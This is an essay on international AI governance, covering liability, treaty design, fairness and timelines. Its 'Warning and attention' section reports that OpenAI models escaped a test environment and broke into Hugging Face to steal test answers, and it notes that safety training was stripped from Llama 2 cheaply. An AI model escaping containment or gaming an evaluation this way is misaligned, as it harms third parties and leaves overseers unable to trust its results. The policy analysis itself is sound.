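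Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that even a huge fine is useless if the company didn't break the law, and that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack to any state. They also note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Higher fines could discourage disclosure further if regulators learn of violations mostly from the violators. One of their remedies is to let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that finding a problem doesn't automatically expose a company to punishment.

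Lawsuits could cost a developer far more than any of these fines, since victims can sue for everything they lost. But they usually have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, which would be hard if an attacker had used three chatbots and a textbook. Europe's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier, but Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Courts would then have to decide how much the developer should have done to keep control of its model.

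A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer would expect to pay at most $1 billion of that, so it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth to everyone.

Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because an insurer would charge careless developers more and might insist on inspecting them. Each American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of cover. If an accident caused more damage than that, all the operators would have to contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has money at stake in the safety of the others, and a similar arrangement would be useful in an agreement among AI developers. But AI cover would be hard to price,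 because insurers have decades of data on reactors and almost none on AI disasters. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

### No court between states

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and it can't enforce its judgments. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States ignored the ruling and used its Security Council veto, which China also has, to block a resolution calling on it to comply.

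In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke assumes that the parties to a limit on training couldn't switch off each other's data centres, so the main penalty for a violation would be damage to a country's reputation. Some researchers have proposed giving the parties keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development elsewhere by withholding its key. That would be a powerful penalty, but it would also let one government disable another's computers during an unrelated quarrel, so it's hard to imagine Washington or Beijing agreeing to it soon.

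The economist Scott Barrett has long studied self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving. His basic result is discouraging. Suppose ten countries can each adopt a safety rule. Each country that adopts it bears a cost of 2.5 and makes a shared disaster less likely, which is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten adopt the rule, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But a country that stays out while the other nine comply gains 9.

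Only three countries will form a stable agreement. Each of them gains 0.5, and none will leave, because the remaining two would then lose money and give up the rule. A fourth country gains 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. If the rule costs 9.5 instead of 2.5, all ten will join, because the agreement collapses if any one of them stays out, but each gains only 0.5. In models like this, treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from them.

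Trade can change the result. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5. This is what a country gets, with the rule costing 2.5 again:

| Other countries already in | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

A small group that cuts off trade with outsiders hurts itself, because it loses more trading partners than the outsiders do. But once more than six others have joined, staying out is worse than joining, and the pressure to join grows with each new member.

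### Montreal and Basel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used this kind of pressure to protect the ozone layer. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They later extended the ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid the restrictions by showing that they followed the treaty's rules. South Korea, a big exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992, when its foreign markets were at risk. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and none has left.

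In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett treats the trade restrictions as central to this success, partly because the threat to impose them was believable. By refusing to trade with outsiders, members also stopped chemical producers from moving abroad to avoid the rules. The punishment in the repeated game, cutting corners, has no such benefit.

In the 1980s, bank regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, but a country that demanded this alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. Japanese banks held little capital and were expanding quickly abroad. In January 1987 the American and British regulators announced a joint standard, which they could apply to foreign banks in New York and London, two cities a large international bank could hardly do without. Japan and the other main financial powers negotiated, and in July 1988 they agreed in Basel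 that international banks would hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

Japan signed under pressure, but it won a concession that let its banks count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital. This made the standard look easy to meet until the Japanese stock market crashed in 1990. Some political scientists think the Americans cared as much about weakening Japanese competitors as about safe banking. Chinese officials could suspect the same of an American AI standard.

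AI has some of the features that made these agreements work. A few countries have most of the customers, advanced chips and large data centres. If the United States and the EU made the same tests a condition of sale, any developer that needed customers there would have to pass them. The certification scheme that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 relies on this. Like the Montreal Protocol, it could also make an exception for countries that meet the standard without signing, and accept their models.

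An AI agreement would also lack other features that discouraged cheating on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Customs officers could check a refrigerator for banned chemicals, but an AI model can be sent abroad as a file, without passing through customs. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals they had to give up, but there is no harmless substitute for a lead in AI. The United States, the most important party, also had little temptation to cheat, because American officials had estimated that the benefits to the country of protecting the ozone layer would exceed the costs even if no other country helped.

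China is the hardest case for both precedents. Japanese banks needed access to New York, but Chinese developers have a huge market at home, and several give their best models away. The United States controls chips that China wants, but it has already restricted their sale for other reasons. It therefore can't threaten to withhold those chips and could only offer to relax the controls in return for compliance.

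### Joining only if others do

The table suggests it would help if a treaty among the ten countries took effect only after eight had ratified it. No country would then risk being one of only three or four bearing the costs, and once the treaty was in effect, the remaining two would do better by joining.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Developers could make a similar conditional promise. For example, they could agree to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, with the promise becoming binding once four of the five leading companies have signed. This would remove the main reason to hesitate in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to cooperate if the others do. It wouldn't stop cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each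 company gains by cheating even if the others comply.

Deciding how many countries must join before a treaty takes effect is difficult. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change couldn't take effect until countries responsible for 55% of the industrialized world's 1990 emissions had joined. After the United States refused, the treaty needed Russia, which used its position to win European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization. The treaty banning nuclear tests has fared worse. All 44 countries it names must ratify it, and it still hasn't taken effect, three decades after it opened for signature in 1996.

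If an AI treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China joined, either country could block it. But a limit on the pace of development makes little sense unless both join. The drafters could apply this condition only to the duties that need it. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is worthwhile whatever other countries do, so that duty could start immediately, while the limit on pace could wait until both countries had joined.

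### Outsiders and open models

A country outside the agreement might catch up while the members hold back. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO. In its example, an outsider that is far behind acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members might have little time to respond. They could slow the outsider down by controlling chip sales, but only if they noticed the purchases in time.

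Outsiders and members that break the rules can also release open-weight models. The Commission's power to recall a model is of little use here, because the developer can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded. The developer can't count on the safeguards it built in either. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

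Fines are also a weak threat to a developer that gives its models away. For any company with less than €500 million in worldwide turnover, the maximum European fine is a flat €15 million. The Commission would struggle to collect that fine from a company with no property in Europe.

Nobody can undo such a release, so a standard has to apply before it happens. Developers could test a model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it, and offer it for some months only through their own servers, where they can still withdraw it. The delay would hurt defenders, who sometimes need open models too, as Hugging Face did against OpenAI's agents.

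The further behind outsiders are, the more members gain by restricting their own models. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If an American company found a dangerous capability and withheld it, a Chinese open-weight model might offer something similar seven months later. The delay would still be valuable if people used it to repair software or stockpile vaccines. Preventing the release altogether would require China to join the agreement.

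### Changing the rules and leaving

Technology will change faster than most treaties do, so the parties need a way to revise the standard. Members of the Montreal Protocol try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The majority must include most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones, and the decision binds everyone, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country can accept or refuse. An AI agreement could let a similar majority lower a computing threshold as training became more efficient, and let each government decide whether to accept entirely new duties.

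A limit on training or pace needs an end date, unlike a duty to test models, which can be as permanent as evacuation tests for airliners. Most people who propose such limits want them to end once AI is safe enough. Finke looked at eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly set out how one country could leave, and that none defined the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The United States used a clause about "extraordinary events" to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it has left.

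*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* compares several ways to decide when a limit should rise:

- *A fixed date* is impossible to dispute, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safe. Developers could also prepare for a sprint on the day the limit ends.
- *A council of experts* could judge the progress of safety research. Governments might disagree with its judgement or resent its power.
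- *A period without serious incidents* would be some evidence of safety. But calm under the limit doesn't show that larger models would be safe, and somebody who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident.
- *A single international AI project* would remove much of the race. It would need extraordinary cooperation, and any country whose membership was essential could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

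Finke recommends a limit lasting five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and disruption to society, and the governments would have to approve them. If the governments couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, a period based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre.

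This plan deals sensibly with the fact that nobody can yet define "safe enough". Its weak point is that the limit ends unless governments agree to extend it, so a country that wants to race only has to reject every proposal for five years. Hovi and Sprinz showed that a veto protects rules that are already in place, but if the rules expire by default, a veto can end them. The limit would be better protected if it continued until the parties agreed to lift it, but governments would then be more reluctant to sign, since one stubborn member could keep it in force after the danger had passed. One possible solution, which Finke suggests, is to let a chosen group of members decide for everyone.

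Under a vague condition such as "until AI is safe", any government could announce early on that the condition had been met and start training. Others would object, but they couldn't show that it had broken the agreement, so it would escape most of the damage to its reputation.

The parties would also trust the agreement less while it lasted. In the repeated game, with a 70% chance of another round each month, developers cooperated if they could detect cheating within five months. If there is also a 20% chance each month that somebody declares the end condition met and the agreement collapses, the chance of another round falls to 56% (0.7 × 0.8), and developers have to detect cheating within three months. A clearer end condition would therefore give inspectors more time.

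## Who sets the minimum and who pays for it

Governments and companies are more likely to stay in an agreement they think is fair. They may care about who writes the rules, or who bears the costs and gets the benefits, and an agreement can be fair in one way but not the other. For example, a few rich countries could write a rule and bear most of its cost themselves, or 190 governments could vote for a rule that bankrupts small developers.

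### Who takes part

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the G20's AI principles. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of them.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 (81%) |
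| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, which was the most possible because one was a statement by the G7 group of rich democracies. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* replied that it makes sense for G7 members to lead, since AI has advanced the most there. This explains why G7 members went first, but China, which isn't in the G7, has one of the two strongest AI industries.

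More countries now take part in international talks and groups on AI. Nearly 170 states attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The China-led World AI Cooperation Organization has grown from 29 members to 38, and Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, has grown from 7 to 25. Some countries belong to both groups, and The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes an unsent American draft letter meant to end that overlap.

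The UN meeting had by far the most participants, but it can't make rules. The White House accord, which sets some deadlines, involves only one government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains why many countries still prefer the UN. They have spent years trying to correct tax and debt arrangements that richer countries designed, and they would rather help write the AI rules than try to change them later.

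### Gomez on companies that write their own rules

The day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few allied companies set safety standards under a competition-law waiver. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he agrees that AI needs guardrails, but calls the companies asking for the waiver a cartel.

His best evidence comes from finance. In 1975 the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, gave three credit-rating firms official status without publishing how others could earn it. Companies that issued bonds paid for their own ratings. The SEC later recognized four more firms, but by 2000 mergers had brought the number back to three. Those three went on to give top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages. Congress required a clearer application process in 2006, yet the original three still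 account for more than 90% of ratings. Opening a closed list later may not restore competition, which is a good argument for making the planned AI standards body publish its criteria before it decides who is qualified to audit models.

Gomez has his own commercial interest. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models* that Cohere sells itself as an alternative for customers who don't want to depend on American providers. When METR reviewed Cohere's safety framework, the framework had no conditions for withholding a model. Gomez could still be right about rating agencies.

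Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that a cartel would ever form, because technology executives are too competitive and Zuckerberg does not want to join one. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies that competitive would also have trouble keeping to a voluntary safety standard.

### Karpf on who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the industry should not regulate itself, however good its leaders' intentions. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and that it could revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient.

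Karpf was especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them to. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who works beside the staff for $80,000 will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money probably comes from people who have invested in Anthropic.

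Amodei's November proposal answers part of this objection, because the evaluators would be required by law and the government could block a model. It doesn't solve the pay problem, which affects government supervisors too. American law bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for a year after they leave their post, and AI evaluators could accept a similar rule.

Companies can also reply that no such law exists yet, and that voluntary evaluators are better than none. Karpf's objection is strongest against treating voluntary evaluators as a substitute for a law.

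### Ryan on a coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies coordinate their rules and share advanced chips with one another while restricting their adversaries' access. Jordan Ryan responded in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute, a research group in Tokyo. Ryan argued that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that countries with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences could suffer most, though they would have had no part in writing the rules.

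Ryan thinks such a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy, because its members couldn't see what countries outside it were doing, and those countries would have little reason to obey it. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider membership than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

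But verification and legitimacy require different members. To verify a limit on training, the coalition mainly needs China and the few other countries with large data centres. Adding 100 countries without large data centres would make the rules more legitimate but would hardly help inspectors. A seat is also not enough by itself. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel, told the Geneva meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

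The United States is the biggest obstacle to Ryan's plan. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* recounts that the United States opposed all multilateral AI governance the day before the UN launched its dialogue in September 2025. No UN body could restrict American models against US opposition.

### Starting small and admitting others later

The main reply to all three critics is that a small group can act sooner. Underdal's law also supports a small group, since each reluctant party added at the start may weaken the rules. Amodei's plan also starts small, with single companies first and democracies next.

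Countries left out when a standard is first written can wait decades for a say in it, as happened with the Basel rules on bank capital. About a dozen rich countries agreed on the rules in 1988, and more than 100 eventually adopted them. But the committee that wrote them didn't admit China, India or Brazil until 2009, after a financial crisis that began in the founding members' banks.

So the reply is convincing for urgent rules, such as testing for help with biological weapons, where waiting for 190 signatures could lead to deaths. It is less convincing if the founders never say when or how others can join. They could publish the entry conditions at the start and require all members to vote on the rules again after three years.

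### The same rule, different costs

Suppose testing and auditing a new model costs any developer $20 million. That is 0.03% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $68 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. Exempting small companies would spare them this cost, but it would also leave people unprotected if one of them made a dangerous model. A common fund, paid for by the largest developers, could instead cover the tests for small ones, so that they meet the same standard. If the largest developers had $200 billion in combined yearly revenue and contributed 0.1% of it, the fund could pay for ten such tests a year.

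Open-weight projects can't follow a rule that requires developers to monitor their users or to withdraw a model after an incident, so such a rule would amount to a ban on open weights. Drafters may want such a ban for the most dangerous models, but they should impose it openly, because many poorer countries rely on free models that they can adapt.

Some limits on progress can also preserve the leaders' advantage. For example, if a leader's models score 100 on some scale and improve by 40% a year, and a follower's score 50 and improve by 60%, then without a limit the follower catches up in a little over five years.

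| Limit | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may go above 110 | Stops within months | Catches up in about 20 months |
| Nobody may improve by more than 20% a year | Slows down | Never catches up |
| Developers must wait before using a model that advances the frontier | Slows down | Unaffected until it reaches the frontier |
| Nobody may train a new model above 60, but existing models stay in use | Keeps its 100 | Stuck at 60 |

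Amodei's waiting period is the third kind of limit, which burdens the leader most. But he combines it with export controls on chips, and he wrote in September that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably see the whole package as closer to the second kind. The MIRI draft treaty partly fits the fourth kind, because it caps new training far below what existing models used. This would give the developers of those models an advantage unless the treaty restricted those models as well.

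### Are the leading companies keeping rivals out?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one company in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that Trump's administration used that term for AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

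There is some evidence for the charge. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Rules can also favour large companies unintentionally. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

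Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, and California's law reserves its strictest duties for large developers. Kahn added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The comparison is generous, because opening a restaurant doesn't require the billions of dollars' worth of chips that frontier AI does.

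OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. If strict rules favored the leading companies, these three should have lobbied for the bill. Anthropic could still be an exception, but government control has hurt it too. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and its competitor Cohere reported "huge" interest from new customers. Amodei has since asked for a law that would give the government more power over releases. His request is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge that Anthropic supports strict rules for its own advantage, although a law with a fixed procedure might also protect the company from sudden orders.

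The evidence justifies suspicion of particular provisions, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's safety concerns are a pretext. The most suspect provisions are fixed costs, closed lists of approved auditors, and thresholds that exempt those who wrote them. For instance, Anthropic supported California's law, whose definition of a frontier model seems to miss most of the company's own 2026 releases. But Anthropic disclosed the figures itself, and its November proposal would cover every frontier model.

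### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known case of countries giving up a powerful technology in return for benefits. Only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs.

| What the states without weapons were promised | What they received |
|---|---|
| "The fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology | Reactors, and help with medicine and farming. After India used civilian technology in a 1974 test, suppliers restricted the most sensitive equipment. |
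| Negotiations "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no date | About 38,000 warheads in 1970, 70,000 in 1986 and 12,000 now. None of the five has disarmed. |
| A treaty banning nuclear tests (promised in 1995) | A text that still isn't in force |
| Efforts towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction (also 1995) | No such zone |

In 1995, the states with nuclear weapons made promises to get the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to make it permanent. The treaty's first 25 years were ending, so the states without weapons had a rare chance to bargain. Once they had agreed to extend it indefinitely, they could no longer threaten to refuse an extension. In 2008, the supplier countries opened civilian nuclear trade to India, which had built weapons and never signed the treaty. Members that had kept their promise not to build weapons noticed that India now got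 much of the trade access they had been given in return.

The treaty survived all this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Most members gain from their neighbours' restraint even if the nuclear powers never disarm. But the unkept promises have made the treaty harder to strengthen. Brazil has refused to accept stricter inspections until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. A review conference in 2015 ended without agreement over the Middle East promise. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

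Ryan cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that an institution can include rivals. It is, but it also shows that broad membership can coexist with very unequal terms. Under a similar bargain over AI, most countries would gain less security from their neighbours' restraint. A country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same, but most countries' neighbours couldn't build a frontier model anyway, and the danger comes from the countries that lead in AI. To persuade others to join, the bargain would have to rely more on the promised benefits and on restraint by the leading countries.

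### What the leaders could offer

At the Geneva meeting, governments disagreed about human rights, which the statement by the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention. EJIL: Talk! identified universal access to AI technology as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. There are several ways to provide it:

| Offer | Can the provider take it back? | Main weakness |
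|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models over the internet | Yes, at once | The recipient depends on the provider's goodwill |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | They need electricity and skilled staff, and could train a rival model |
| Open-weight models | No | They spread dangerous abilities too |
| Money for training, testing and infrastructure | Only future payments | Donors may stop paying |

Access to models is cheap to provide and easy to suspend after a breach, but being easy to suspend also makes it an unreliable reward. After the American restrictions in June, the British government began studying how losing access to frontier models would hurt the country, Kahn reported. Britain is a close ally, and countries with less influence in Washington have more reason to worry. Access is also worth little to people who are still offline, who make up a third of humanity according to António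 Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, in Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026).

China offers open models instead. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported that in July Xi called for countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". China can't take back a model it has released, but it has no obligation to release the next one. Also in July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models.

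Money could come from governments, as in the global fund for AI that the UN advisory body proposed, or from developers. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Suppose a company promises 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. With world output at $120 trillion, it would give away $160 billion if it made $2 trillion, and nothing if it made $1 trillion. Companies might accept such a clause because they don't expect to pay, but for the same reason the clause offers poorer countries nothing now.

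A workable bargain would probably combine these offers. Countries could first receive training, testing equipment and safe open models, none of which could be taken back. Access to frontier models could depend on continued compliance, provided that an independent body, rather than the provider, decides whether a country has broken the rules.

### A test of fairness

Four questions can help a reader judge a proposed minimum:

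1. Can those who must follow the rules help change them, and do outsiders know how and when they can join?
2. Could the smallest developer capable of causing the harm afford to comply, and would the largest have to change anything?
3. If everyone complied for five years, would the rule itself have kept the followers behind?
4. If some parties give something up in return for a promise, does the promise have a date, and what can they do if nobody keeps it?

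The Montreal Protocol does well on all four, partly because its poorer members got both a say in tightening the limits and help with the cost. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does badly on the last two. A 90-day wait for models that advance the frontier does well on the second and third because it slows the leaders most. How well it does on the first depends on who decides what counts as the frontier.

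## Political conditions for human control over the terms

Any minimum standard that governments write today will need changes within a few years, and people must still be able to make them. That requires time to negotiate and some warning that the current terms are failing. Voters have to care enough to reward politicians who act, and governments need staff and tools to carry out what voters want. Power also has to stay spread out, because a leader or company that nobody can resist has little reason to honour an agreement.

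### Time

Governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force. Meanwhile, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes technological progress. The last column shows how much that length would grow during each negotiation if the rate held.

| Treaty | Talks began | In force | Growth in the length of tasks |
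|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | 12 times |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 | October 1972 | 30 times |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 350 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | Hundreds of millions of times |

The trend would have to end long before it reached the last figure, at which a one-hour task would have become one that takes tens of thousands of years. But even in the time it took to negotiate the fastest of these treaties, negotiators would have ended up writing rules for models quite unlike the ones they started with.

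The test ban is more encouraging than its row in the table suggests, because negotiators can move quickly when the technical work is already done and they accept a narrower agreement. The final talks in Moscow took ten days, partly because scientists and diplomats had already spent years working out how to detect nuclear explosions. The governments also left underground tests out of the treaty because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

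The time available to agree on standards depends on how soon recursive self-improvement begins. The Institute for Progress found some support for the claim that AI companies are close to automating their own research. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In one experiment, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar five to seven days, though two people are a small comparison group. METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

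Automating research might not speed it up much. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, automated researchers may be needed just to keep progress at its present rate. Companies could also run short of data, or find that skills learned on problems with checkable answers don't carry over to messier work. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capability, although Anthropic's own tests showed a steeper trend for its Mythos models.

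Evidence since August leans towards acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, and OpenAI's perplexity record shows pretraining improving quickly again. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that many experts think an "intelligence explosion" is plausible within two years, which is about how long the Montreal Protocol took.

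### Warning and attention

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face had noticed and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

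Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that calls for a slowdown had come mostly from academics, AI sceptics and opponents of data centres, but that by the end of July company co-founders and chief scientists were making them too. Mowshowitz had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but after the break-in he wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models. Alarm rose again in September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit with a widely shared warning about the end of the world. Shortly afterwards, the heads of the leading companies endorsed slower development.

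The public's view of the pace of AI hardly changed. In February, before the incidents, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, a poll by the research centre AP-NORC put the figure at 64% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The two polls offered slightly different answer options, so the comparison is rough, and people who were already worried may have become more so. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found little change since March in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53%). The incidents seem to have moved insiders much more than voters.

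This warning also came about partly by luck. Hugging Face spotted the intruders, OpenAI chose to explain its part, and the damage was small. A less capable victim might have noticed nothing, and state law would probably not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. The first incident the public heard about might then have been a later one that was too serious to undo.

### Trump's statements from September to November

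President Trump's position matters because he can sign or veto a federal law and decides what American negotiators offer China. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He and his adviser David Sacks defended minimal regulation that weekend (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*, 2026). On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 24 September he expected no guardrails to come out of his summit with Xi (Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

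Five days later Trump signed the White House accord, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

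His tone changed more than his policy. He had allowed for guardrails in September and still opposed strong regulation in November, and China was his main concern throughout. But he stopped claiming that the dangers were imaginary. His friendliest remark about guardrails came just after the midterm elections on 3 November. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) had reported that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The timing may be a coincidence. If it isn't, public opinion has some influence on him, although he could change his mind again just as quickly.

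### Public support

American polls show broad support for safety rules, but the answers depend a lot on the question. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* includes one of the few recent poll questions about working with other countries.

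| Poll (2026) | Who answered | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries on AI, or act independently? | About 60% of Democrats would coordinate; about 60% of Republicans would act alone |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
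| Bryson Gillette, September | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac, September | US adults | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September | US adults | Which of four options for the pace of AI comes closest to your view? | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |

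Many people who would accept a pause in AI development when asked about it on its own seem to prefer something milder. In one poll, 68% of US voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026)). But when Quinnipiac offered respondents a slowdown as well as a stop, only 30% chose the stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

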